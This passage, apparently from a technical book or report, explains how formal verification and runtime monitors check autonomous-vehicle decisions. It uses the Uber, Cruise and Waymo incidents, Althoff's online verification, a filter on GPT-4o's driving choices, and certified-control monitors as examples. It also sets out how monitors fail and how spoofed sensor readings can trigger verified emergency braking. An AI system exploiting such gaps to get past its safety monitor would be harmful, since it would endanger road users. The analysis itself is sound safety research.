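The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the typical goal of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. But whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored its earlier positions. It therefore kept treating the woman as an object that had just appeared, and never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path.

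Throughout this, the decision logic could have satisfied a reasonable property:

□(B object_in_path ⇒ ◇≤t (A new_plan ∨ A emergency_response))

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the system did not believe that anything was even partly in its path, so the property required nothing of it. Once it formed that belief, it immediately planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds before impact, this plan no longer worked, and the emergency response began.

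Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so the emergency response began by suppressing braking for one second to give the system time to verify the hazard or the operator time to take over. If the system's maximum permitted braking could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would brake that hard. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because the engineers had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften a crash. The system gave no warning when the second began. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

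The logic could therefore also have satisfied the property "never brake hard within a second of detecting an emergency". Like the toy controller, which waits for a second reading, it guarded against a false belief. Here the belief was true and the delay was harmful. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², which would have stopped it in just under 21 metres if the brakes had taken full effect at once. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and at that rate the car would have hit her at about 17.5 mph. Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. With both limits, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph even without the delay.

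An earlier correct belief would have made far more difference. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and braking at less than 3 m/s² would have stopped it in time. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the company's own claim, but it is consistent with these distances.

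After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. The property □(reclassified ⇒ history_kept) expresses this behaviour, and a model checker could test it without information about what the object is. Some false beliefs come from ordinary faults in program logic, which formal methods can find. But keeping the history would not have helped if the sensors had not detected the woman at all.

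### San Francisco: pulling over with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres). In its recall filing the following month, Cruise said the car's collision detection software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car therefore tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

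The decision logic could have satisfied □(B side_collision ⇒ ◇ pulled_over). This is a sensible property, since a car that stays in a traffic lane after a minor bump endangers others, and the law may require a minimal risk manoeuvre. The logic could even have satisfied a property written for this very danger:

□(B person_underneath ⇒ ¬A moves)

The car apparently had no such belief, so this property did not stop it. A safer version, applied after any collision, reverses the burden:

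□(A moves ⇒ B nobody_underneath)

The first version lets the car move when it has no information about what is underneath, whereas the second requires it to have checked. The grid taxi's guard `~B human_controller_ready` treated missing information as the first version does. With the second version, though, a car that cannot see beneath itself has to wait in the lane for a human after every collision. That seems acceptable, because collisions are rare and moving off over a person can be fatal.

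### School buses: a new prediction and a wrong answer

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began driving past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to make room.

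The decision logic could have satisfied the property □(B impeding_priority_vehicle ⇒ ◇ A proceeds) both before and after the release. Waymo says the feature already existed and the new predictions made it cause trouble. A team that checked only the rule would have had no reason to repeat its proof after the update, and the proof would have succeeded again if they had.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The update was meant to keep the cars stopped for a school bus with active signals, even when they believed they were in another vehicle's way. This kind of repair doesn't require perfect predictions, because a false belief of that sort can no longer override the duty to wait. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions from the fault.

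A model checker could find such a conflict between two rules if the environment model allows both beliefs at once. An engineer might leave that combination out, reasoning that nobody can hold up a bus that has stopped for children. The proof would then miss the fault, because the model would include only beliefs that could be true together.

The repaired rule still depends on the vehicle's belief that the bus's signals are active. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, met an oncoming school bus that had stopped to pick up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Nobody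 was hit. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting.

Here the logic could have satisfied two good properties. The car never passes a school bus while believing the bus's signals are active, □(B signals_active ⇒ ¬A passes), and it stops and asks when unsure. The false belief came from a human assistant, and the preliminary account does not explain why the assistant gave that answer.

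If engineers checked an agent program for this situation with AJPF, the checker would treat the assistant's reply as another input and try both "Yes" and "No". The program would pass in both cases, because after a "No" it no longer believes that the signals are active. To expose the danger, the engineers would have to represent the bus's signals separately from the reply and allow the two to differ. The property □(signals_active ⇒ ¬A passes) would then fail.

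One possible fix is to treat a "No" as permission to pass only if the car's own cameras also show no active signals. The car may then wait a minute or two for a bus unnecessarily, but it would be less likely to pass wrongly and hit a child. However, if the car asked because its cameras were unreliable in that situation, this rule might leave it waiting until the bus drove away.

Another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*, 2026). On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what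 caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

The January incident shows how such incidents could continue even if the update works as described. The update governs what a car does when it believes the signals are active, but the car in Austin had been told they were not. The investigation will have to establish whether this explains the other incidents.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a later Waymo recall in which, by contrast, the car detected the hazard but responded badly. On faster roads, it might slow down for a potentially impassable flooded lane but not stop. The property □(B flooded_lane ⇒ ◇ stopped) would fail, so a check of the decision logic could find this fault without any model of cameras or water.

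### Asking how likely a failure is

If a model includes sensor errors, a crash is almost always possible in that model, because a sensor could miss a person in every frame. Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each step and calculates how likely the crash is.

In *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018) automatically translate agent programs into models for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. They use two kinds of model. In a discrete-time Markov chain, each state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. A Markov decision process also contains choices with no assigned probabilities, such as which of several applicable plans the agent selects. If every plan has a different triggering condition, no such choice arises and a Markov chain is enough.

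In a Markov chain, the query P=?[F crash] gives the probability that a crash eventually happens (F is another way of writing ◇). In a Markov decision process, that probability depends on how the open choices are made, so engineers ask for the lowest or highest possible value, written Pmin or Pmax.

Izzo and colleagues proved that the translation works if the probabilities of the agent's perceptions and of its actions succeeding are known. The programmer has to supply these probabilities, so premise 5 is still needed, but it changes from "the beliefs are true" to "the beliefs are wrong as often as the model assumes". The new premise is easier to defend but still needs evidence from outside the model.

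### A parking vehicle that checks its own plans

Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues (2021) used PRISM together with MCMAS, a model checker for systems of agents, in *Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles*. Their vehicle, a small electric truck that they also simulated, looks for a space in a car park. It normally drives at 5 mph but slows to 2 mph if a moving object comes within six metres in front or two metres on any other side. It stops if the object comes within three metres in front or one metre on any other side.

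They used MCMAS before the vehicle drove, to check the agent's rules for consistency and stability. Rules are inconsistent if two of them can set the same variable to different values at the same time. They are unstable if the agent can keep applying them forever without its conclusions settling. For a variable b, the formula for consistency is

AG ¬(EX b ∧ EX ¬b)

AG means "in every reachable state", and EX means "in at least one possible next state". The formula therefore rules out any reachable state from which b could be true in one possible next state and false in another. MCMAS covered 1,052,670 reachable states in 0.038 seconds.

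This check would catch the school-bus conflict. If one rule required the car to stay when a bus had active signals and another required it to go when it was holding up a bus, the rules would be inconsistent whenever the car believed both conditions held, and MCMAS would return a counterexample. But consistent beliefs can all be false. For example, "the left lane is empty" and "I may move left" are consistent with each other, but both are false when a motorcyclist is in the left lane.

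PRISM runs in the vehicle. Every 100 milliseconds, the agent updates a model of each moving object nearby and calculates the highest probability that the vehicle's current path leads too close to that object. In the worked example, a pedestrian and a car approach from ahead. The model gives the pedestrian a 60% chance of continuing in the same lane, 30% of moving behind the car for safety and 10% of stopping. It gives the car's driver a 60% chance of slowing down, 30% of continuing at the same speed and 10% of stopping.

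| Other road user | States in the model | Time taken | Highest collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1,238 | 0.036 s | 0.252 |
| Car | 659 | 0.019 s | 0.003 |

The two checks together take 55 milliseconds, which fits into the 100-millisecond cycle. If the agent compared two possible paths and each took that long to check, the total would be 110 milliseconds, which is too long.

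The figure of 0.252 is the probability that the vehicle will come too close to the pedestrian, not that it will hit them. It applies to the planned path, before the agent changes the plan or the stopping rule takes effect. The calculation is meant to make the agent look for a better path. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues concede that their speeds and probabilities may not match how the road users really behave.

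The printed formula for coming too close also has a gap. It counts a violation only if the vehicle and the pedestrian differ in both coordinates, so it misses cases where the pedestrian is directly in front of the vehicle or at the same point. The paper may have misprinted "greater than or equal to" as "greater than". If the program contained the same formula, the reported probabilities could be too low.

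The only uncertainty in this example is what other people will do. The model includes one pedestrian and one car where the sensors place them, with no allowance for sensor error. A person the sensors miss is not in the model, so PRISM calculates no probability of hitting them.

### From missed frames to missed stops

A similar calculation can cover sensor errors. Suppose a camera misses a person in 10% of frames, and the errors are independent between frames. If the car brakes after a single detection, it fails to brake within n frames only if the camera misses the person in all of them, which has probability 0.1ⁿ. For five frames, that is one in 100,000.

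The toy controller needs two successive detections. Let m be the probability of a miss, and qₙ the probability that n frames contain no two successive detections. Such a sequence must begin either with a miss or with a detection followed by a miss, so

qₙ = m·qₙ₋₁ + (1 − m)·m·qₙ₋₂, where q₀ = q₁ = 1

With m = 0.1, q₂ is 0.19 and q₅ is about 0.013. The controller therefore fails to brake within five frames in about one encounter in 79, more than a thousand times as often as a controller that brakes after one detection.

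Waiting reduces false alarms. If the camera falsely detects a person in one frame in 1,000 and takes ten frames a second, a car that brakes after one detection brakes unnecessarily about every 100 seconds. The toy controller does so about once every 28 hours.

These results depend on the errors being independent, and in practice they often are not. A person in dark clothes against a dark hedge is as hard to see in the next frame as in this one. Suppose the camera never detects 2% of people, and misses each of the others in about 8.2% of frames. Averaged over everybody, it still misses a person in 10% of frames.

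| Frames | One detection, independent errors | Two in a row, independent errors | One detection, correlated errors | Two in a row, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 19% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 11% | 2.1% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.006% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Each entry is the probability that the car has not braked after that number of frames. If errors are correlated, a car that brakes after one detection is 2,000 times as likely to fail to brake within five frames as it would be if errors were independent. More frames hardly help, because the probability never falls below 2%. A test that measures only the share of missed frames cannot distinguish the two cases, since the share is 10% in both.

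In Tempe, the system went about four seconds without predicting that the woman would cross its path. A model that treats errors as independent would have given such a long series of mistakes a probability near zero. But these mistakes had a common cause, because each time the system reclassified her, it discarded information it needed for the next prediction.

PRISM can handle correlated errors if engineers add a variable for whether a person is hard to see and give it a probability, but that probability is hard to estimate. Thousands of frames of the same person provide little evidence about it, so a test needs many different people in different clothes and light. To show with 95% confidence that the camera completely misses fewer than one person in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 varied encounters with no complete misses.

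A second type of sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. Darkness affects a camera but not lidar, which supplies its own light, whereas thick fog can impair both. Engineers who multiply the two sensors' error rates wrongly assume that the sensors fail independently, the same mistake as multiplying error rates across frames.

### Adding faults to the model

Engineers can also test decision logic without knowing how often faults occur. In fault injection, they add errors to the model, such as a missed reading or a late message, and check whether the property still holds. The computer scientists Arcile, Devillers and Klaudel took a similar approach with VerifCar, a framework that models communicating vehicles as timed automata, like those used for the platoon. They used it to examine how message delays affect the vehicles' decisions.

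For the toy controller, the question might be how many readings it can miss and still brake in time. Suppose an obstacle is present from the first reading. Without faults, the controller brakes at the second reading. One missed reading can delay braking until the fourth, if the sequence is detection, miss, detection, detection. Two can delay it until the sixth. f missed readings can delay it until reading 2f + 2, because each miss can also cancel the detection before it.

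At 30 m/s and ten readings a second, the car travels three metres before braking if there are no faults, nine metres with one miss and 15 metres with two. Engineers can add this distance to the gap the car has to keep. The result holds wherever the misses occur in the sequence of readings, as long as there are no more than f of them. If each reading independently has a 10% chance of being a miss, four readings contain at most one miss about 95% of the time. If the camera never detects a person, the number of misses will exceed any such limit.

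The property in a fault-injection check must refer to the actual obstacle, not just to the vehicle's belief about it. AJPF's random perceptions already include every possible false report, and a guarantee that is conditional on the vehicle's beliefs can hold under all of them. Such a guarantee does not show robustness to sensor faults, because it does not depend on whether the beliefs are true.

### Objects that aren't there

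Faults can be deliberate as well as random. Someone who wants to cause a crash can make the sensing software report an obstacle on a motorway when the road ahead is clear. The decision logic then makes a verified emergency stop, as □(B obstacle ⇒ ◇≤t A brakes) requires, and the driver behind may hit the car. A correct proof makes this attack more reliable because it guarantees that the car will brake.

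The earlier probabilities offer no protection against deception. Two successive false detections are very unlikely to happen by chance, but a false object that stays in view for two frames stops the toy controller in a tenth of a second. Waiting longer before braking would make deception harder but would also delay braking for real people, as the one-second suppression did in Tempe.

Comparing two sensors involves a similar trade-off. Suppose each sensor misses 10% of people and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of frames, and all errors are independent.

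| Rule | People missed in a frame | False alarms in a frame |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports a person | 1% | 0.2% |
| Brake only if both report a person | 19% | 0.0001% |

If the car stops when either of its two sensors reports a person, an attacker can stop it by deceiving one sensor. If it stops only when both report a person, the attacker has to deceive both to stop it, but can make it ignore a real person by blinding only one. A model checker can confirm that the car follows either rule, but it can't determine which rule is safer, because that depends on which errors and attacks are more likely.

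Engineers can reduce the harm from either mistake by making the first response moderate. Suppose a car doing 50 km/h brakes at 4 m/s² as soon as one sensor reports an obstacle, and at 8 m/s² half a second later if the other sensor reports it too. It needs about 15 metres to stop, compared with 12 metres if it brakes fully at once and 19 metres if it waits half a second before braking fully. If the first report turns out to be false, the car has slowed by only 7 km/h in that half-second, and the driver behind has faced much gentler braking.

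## Checking decisions while the vehicle drives

Engineers who verify decision logic in advance have to cover every situation the vehicle might meet, but runtime verification only has to cover the one it is in. Before the vehicle carries out a decision, a separate program checks it against a formal property, using the positions and speeds that the sensors report at that moment. If the decision fails the check, the vehicle takes a different action that has already passed.

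Checking decisions while the vehicle drives makes premise 1 easier to support. Engineers have to show that the checking program is correct and that no command reaches the brakes or steering without passing its check, but they no longer have to show that the decision logic in the car matches a verified model. The decision logic can then be code that changes every week or a neural network that people can't interpret.

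### Planners too large to verify

A learned planner is a neural network trained on examples rather than programmed with rules. Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit has two cases. Twenty units have about a million combinations of cases, and 300 have more combinations than the observable universe has atoms. Verification tools can rule out many combinations without examining them, but in *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) judged that the tools of the time could not handle the scale of deep networks or units of this kind. Tools may have improved since, but the number of combinations still doubles with each added unit.

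If the network works directly from camera images, engineers must cope with its size and also with the earlier problem of defining exactly what a person looks like to a camera. Retraining can also change numbers throughout the network, so a proof about the old version does not carry over to the retrained one.

A runtime check treats the planner only as a source of proposals, so it does not depend on how much of the planner is learned. That share is hard to establish for vehicles on public roads in 2026. Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that cars typically made decisions using machine learning and complex algorithms. But the Highway Pilot planner was ordinary C++, and testers of Baidu Apollo's planner could count its functions and yes-or-no decisions. None of these sources gives the learned share of any planner in service today, and a developer's own description would not prove that its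 planner is safe.

### A plan with a stop attached

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has worked on such checks for more than a decade. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated one in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Magdici and Althoff, in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, added an emergency manoeuvre that the vehicle always keeps ready. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a later version, which repeats these steps in every planning cycle:

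1. The planner proposes an intended trajectory. It usually aims for a comfortable ride and considers only what other road users will most likely do.
2. For each other road user, the checker computes all the space that this person or vehicle could occupy at each future moment, given any move that physics and the traffic rules allow.
3. The checker finds the last moment on the intended trajectory at which the vehicle could still avoid all of this space by braking or steering.
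4. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which leads to a safe state such as a standstill in a permitted place.
5. If it finds one, the vehicle may follow the intended trajectory up to that moment, with the fail-safe trajectory stored as the continuation. If it finds none, the vehicle keeps to the plan from the previous cycle, which ends in its own stored stop.

The second step uses reachability analysis, which computes the set of all states a system can reach within a given time. These sets grow quickly. If a car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s², it could travel between 7.5 and 12.5 metres in one second, and between 10 and 30 metres in two. Pek and Althoff require only the first part of the intended trajectory and the stored stop to avoid such regions, because requiring this of the whole trajectory would rule out many ordinary plans.

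The third step depends on what the vehicle can physically do. Pek and Althoff limited their test car to braking at 4 m/s² and assumed a response time of 0.3 seconds. At 45 km/h, it then has to start braking 23 metres before a stationary obstacle. Their formula for the time needed to move into the next lane is

t = √(2d/a) + δ

Here d is the sideways distance, a the sideways acceleration and δ the response time of the steering. With the paper's values of 3.5 metres, 8 m/s² and 0.3 seconds, t is 1.24 seconds, so the car can start to steer as late as 15 metres before the obstacle. The formula doesn't include the time needed to straighten up afterwards, so the checker still has to plan a path into the next lane. If it finds none, the car carries out the stop already planned.

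### Why each accepted plan protects the next cycle

Pek and Althoff sketch a proof by induction that the vehicle always has a safe plan. The vehicle starts at a standstill. If its first plan passes the check, it may drive off. Otherwise it stays where it is, which counts as a fail-safe trajectory.

Suppose the car is carrying out an accepted plan in some later cycle. If the next plan passes the check, the car switches to it; otherwise it continues with the current plan, which ends in a stop that avoids a collision whatever other road users lawfully do. Either way, the car has an accepted plan in the following cycle, so the same argument applies to every cycle for the rest of the drive.

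The argument works only if the stored plan ends in a state from which the vehicle can avoid collisions forever. A five-second plan that ended at 50 km/h one metre behind a lorry would avoid collisions for those five seconds but leave the car no safe way to continue. Pek and Althoff therefore require the final state to lie in a set of indefinitely safe states, which they call an "invariably safe set". To find such states quickly, they use states in which the car is far enough from the vehicle ahead to brake behind it or swerve around it.

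The starting condition is easy to meet in a parked car but harder if a driver switches the system on at 100 km/h, because no stored stop exists yet. The system would have to find one before taking control, and leave the driver in control if they were following the car ahead too closely.

### Tests with a BMW

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series and describe three of them. In the first, they replaced the planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and swung the car from side to side. This planner accelerated the car to about 36 km/h towards a foam dummy car without reacting to it. After seven seconds, the car switched to the stored trajectory and stopped just short of the dummy.

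In the second experiment, the BMW swerved onto the shoulder when a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard. In the third, it swerved into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian whose movement was simulated. Verification took 13, 26 and 23 milliseconds in the three experiments, on a desktop processor that the researchers had slowed from 3.2 to 1.2 GHz. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 36 centimetres in 26 milliseconds.

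To find out how often the check would intervene in real traffic, a human drove the BMW along a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times in March 2019. The researchers ran the check on the recordings afterwards, treating the driver's inputs as the intended trajectory. On the drive with the most interventions, 6,056 of 6,157 checks succeeded and 101 failed. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

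| Reason for the failed check | Number | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | justified |
| Prediction ignored right-of-way rules | 33 | unjustified |
| Numerical solver found no trajectory | 14 | unjustified |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | unjustified |

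Only 29 of the failures therefore involved an identified hazard on the road. The unjustified failures still made up less than 1% of all checks. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%, after which it could have resumed normal driving. Pek and Althoff conclude that passengers would not immediately have noticed it, but they do not examine how the driver behind would have reacted.

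In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), from the same group, the simulated vehicle executed only safe trajectories in recorded urban scenarios, even with a planner that was unaware of other road users. Pek (2020) reports the same result for planners that used machine learning in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*. Althoff said in a TUM announcement (2020) that the safety module causes no loss of driving performance. That is the developers' own claim about simulations, and the induction proof does not support it because it concerns only safety.

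### A driver who breaks the rules

The guarantee covers "legal safety", which means that the vehicle does not cause an accident as long as other road users obey traffic rules. Pek and Althoff argue that the vehicle would not be accountable if another driver cut it off and they collided. The guarantee is useful in court, but it does not protect passengers from such a collision.

Once a driver has broken a rule, the checker can drop the assumption that this driver will obey it and enlarge the predicted space that driver's car may occupy. This helps if enough time remains to find a new plan.

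Suppose the prediction assumes that cars on a side road stop at a stop sign and can brake at up to 5 m/s². A car approaches the stop line at 10 m/s. It can still stop until it is ten metres from the line, so before then there is no sign that it won't. At that point, the ego vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h and is 15 metres from where the paths cross. The stop line is two metres from the ego vehicle's path, so if the other driver doesn't stop, the car enters that path 1.2 seconds later. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² after a response time of 0.3 seconds, it needs 16 metres to stop and hits the other car at roughly 16 km/h. If it keeps going, the other car hits its side. The stored plan was correct when the checker accepted it, but it relied on the other driver stopping.

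The BMW's checker did not yet include right-of-way rules, so it would have accounted for this driver. The missing rules also caused 33 of the 54 unjustified failures, for example when the BMW turned right and the prediction included the possibility that an oncoming car would turn left into the same road. Adding the rules would prevent such interventions but also remove the protection against drivers who break those rules. Engineers could reduce this conflict by assuming that others usually give way but keeping enough distance to stay safe in some cases when they don't. The car would then drive more slowly at every junction.

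People can also exceed the prediction's limits without breaking any rule. In the BMW experiments, the prediction limited pedestrians to 2 m/s. A child who runs into the road at 3 m/s leaves the predicted space almost at once and may be a metre beyond its edge after one second.

Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect obstacles as soon as they come into view, so hidden people need separate treatment. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) extends the prediction to road users who might be out of sight. A checker that uses this extended prediction would limit the car's speed near blocked views, much like the rule suggested by the Santa Monica collision.

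### When the stored stop is dangerous

A fallback can be harmful even if it keeps the vehicle from hitting anything ahead. When the BMW stays in its lane, its checker ignores the vehicles behind, because the law requires them to keep a safe distance. The BMW's braking limit of 4 m/s² would have prevented the rear-end collision in the earlier example of two cars one second apart. But gentler braking has to begin earlier, so the limit makes the checker intervene more often.

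Engineers could include the car behind in the prediction, but if its driver is tailgating, the checker might find no acceptable stop. Ignoring that driver at least leaves the vehicle with a plan to avoid whatever is in front.

The fallback also relies on premise 4. If the stored stop requires braking at 4 m/s² and the road is too icy for that, the car will leave the verified path. Pek and Althoff suggest enlarging the obstacles in the model to allow for errors in following the path, but they do not focus on this. Enlarging obstacles by half a metre helps with small steering errors but not with ice. If ice halves the expected braking, a stop from 45 km/h takes 20 metres more.

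### Filtering the decisions of a language model

A check that only rejects plans can leave a vehicle stopping repeatedly while its planner tries one forbidden manoeuvre after another. *Specification-Compliant Driving Corridors for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles* (Irani Liu and Althoff, 2023) describes a method that instead computes all the regions through which the vehicle could drive without breaking a rule or hitting anything. The planner then searches only within these corridors. Critical situations leave fewer corridors, so the computation is faster when time is short.

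*Specification-Compliant Reachability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles Using On-the-Fly Model Checking* (Lercher and Althoff, 2024) describes a faster method that checks the rules while it computes the regions. If a rule forbids crossing a line, for example, the program immediately discards every state across the line and does not explore where the car could go from there.

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies this technique to decisions from a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. The system gives the model a description of the traffic in words, and the model returns a ranked list of up to three decisions. Each decision combines a speed action (keep speed, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (stay, move left or move right). SanDRA translates each decision into a temporal formula and computes which states the car could reach while satisfying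 it. If no such states remain at some point within the time considered, SanDRA rejects the decision and tries the next.

In one simulated case, a car approached a junction at 28 km/h, and the researchers had told the language model GPT-4o to "drive faster". GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate and move right, but the reachable set became empty after 2.4 seconds because a vehicle ahead blocked all the remaining space. Its second choice, moving right at the same speed, also failed. SanDRA accepted the third, slowing down in the lane. When the researchers added traffic rules, this third choice failed too, because the car was too close to the vehicle ahead to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly. The car then followed a fail-safe trajectory to a stop.

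Lin and colleagues also compared SanDRA with DiLu, another driving system based on a language model, using 30 runs in a motorway simulator for each of three traffic settings. "Likely moves" means the checker predicted one path for each other car, and "all moves" means it allowed for every move the assumptions permit.

| System | Collision-free runs, four lanes, lighter traffic | Four lanes, denser traffic | Five lanes, denser traffic | Share of steps with emergency braking |
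|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 28 | 16 | 23 | not applicable |
| SanDRA, likely moves | 25 | 22 | 25 | 6.5–7.3% |
| SanDRA, likely moves and traffic rules | 30 | 29 | 30 | 25.0–26.1% |
| SanDRA, all moves | 30 | 30 | 30 | 3.8–7.9% |
| SanDRA, all moves and traffic rules | 30 | 30 | 30 | 25.8–26.9% |

How a filter predicts other cars' moves matters more than whether the vehicle has one. When SanDRA considered only the likely moves of other cars, it crashed more often in lighter traffic than DiLu, which had no formal check, though with 30 runs the difference could be due to chance. When other cars did something unexpected, SanDRA's emergency braking sometimes came too late because no safe action was left. SanDRA had no collisions when it considered all moves.

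Each run lasted six seconds, so the 90 runs in each table row total nine minutes of driving. The simulator had no proper emergency manoeuvre, so the researchers used a stronger version of its "slower" command instead of a verified stop.

The rate of emergency braking was high partly because most runs began with the car already too close to the vehicle ahead, so it had to brake to create a safe distance. Starting this close violates the starting condition of the induction proof. In lighter traffic, the version with all moves and traffic rules drove an average of 86 metres per run, compared with 114 metres for the version without the rules. However, the version without the rules obeyed the rule against unjustified hard braking in only about half of the steps.

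Checking a decision took 0.033 seconds on average. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer, and a car at 50 km/h travels 77 metres in that time. Qwen3, a smaller model running locally, took 0.67 seconds (the paper gives its size as both 8 billion and 0.8 billion parameters). The simulated car received a new decision every 0.2 seconds, so the simulator must have waited for GPT-4o. A real car would have to carry out its stored plan to stop, and might have stopped before the answer arrived. Checking all 12 possible decisions without a language model was faster than waiting for one to reply. SanDRA can find a safe decision without the model, so the model is useful only if its ranking improves the driving.

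An accepted decision does not guarantee that a safe path exists. Lin and colleagues slightly enlarge the set of states that the ego vehicle can reach. If the enlarged set is empty, no path exists, but a non-empty set may still contain only states that the real car cannot reach. The trajectory planner therefore has to find a path within the set, and the stored stop has to cover the cases in which it finds none. Enlarging the space that other cars may occupy, by contrast, can only make the check stricter.

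### Model checkers that plan

Some researchers use a model checker to find the manoeuvre itself. In *Simulation and Model Checking for Close to Real-time Overtaking Planning* (2021), Pagojus, Miller and colleagues gave the model checker Spin a snapshot of the traffic around a simulated car and used it to check the claim that no overtaking manoeuvre could succeed. Any counterexample was a sequence of actions for overtaking safely in the model, which the car then carried out.

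Spin's search took only about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and exchanging messages with the simulator took about three seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 42 metres in that time, so the snapshot is out of date before the plan arrives. On average, the simulated car drove at least 40 kilometres and overtook 214 vehicles before a collision. Inaccurate sensor readings caused most of the collisions.

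*Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) removes the compilation delay by building a small model checker into the control code of a low-powered robot. When the robot meets an obstacle, the program makes a simplified model of its immediate surroundings and searches for a sequence of steps around it. This lets the robot get out of a cul-de-sac, where a robot that plans only one step ahead can become trapped. The method runs in real time without precomputed data. It assumes that nothing else moves and that errors in the lidar readings stay within a fixed limit, so it does not transfer directly to a motorway. It also has no stored stopping manoeuvre, which a faster vehicle would need if the search found no way around an obstacle.

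A model checker can also filter an AI driving agent's actions before they reach the vehicle's controls. *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* proposes a "shield" that replaces or blocks any action that breaks a safety rule.

### Making the planner supply evidence

All these checks use information from the sensing software. If that software misses a motorcyclist and the planner selects a move into the motorcyclist's lane, the checker approves the move because it uses the same list of objects. The checks therefore depend on premise 5, and adding a verified checker does not support that premise.

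Aircraft engineers have long used a simple controller to supervise a complex one. The Boeing 777 has a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design. Jackson and colleagues argue that this approach does not suit cars well, because interpreting the sensor data is more complicated and error-prone than choosing the controls. A supervisor with its own simple perception would have trouble preventing collisions in a wide range of conditions while also avoiding unnecessary interventions and staying small enough to verify.

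In snow, for example, lidar beams reflect off snowflakes as well as obstacles. A supervisor that brakes when 10% of the beams return early might stop on an empty road in heavy snow, yet miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer than 10% of them. With a threshold of 90%, it would miss far more obstacles. A program that can distinguish snowflakes from motorcycles might avoid both mistakes, but would probably be too complex to verify.

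In certified control, the main software must submit a certificate to justify each action it proposes. The certificate contains selected sensor readings and, if needed, an interpretation of them. Each sensor digitally signs its readings, so the main software can choose which to include but cannot alter them. A small monitor then checks whether the evidence supports the action. If it doesn't, the monitor blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

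To drive straight ahead, for example, the main software has to submit lidar readings from beams that travelled far enough without hitting anything. The monitor checks that these beams cover the whole path densely enough. Neighbouring beams 0.2 degrees apart are 17 centimetres apart at a distance of 50 metres, which is too close for a person to fit between them. The main software can leave out beams that hit snowflakes, but if it left out the beams that hit a person, the gap in the coverage would be too wide to pass the check.

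The monitor does not need to recognise anything, so it can be much smaller than the software it supervises. In Tempe, the car's software kept changing its classification of the woman, but a monitor of this kind could have detected that something was blocking the lane without classifying it. However, a certificate about free space covers only the present, so it would have passed while she was still walking towards the lane and the path ahead was clear.

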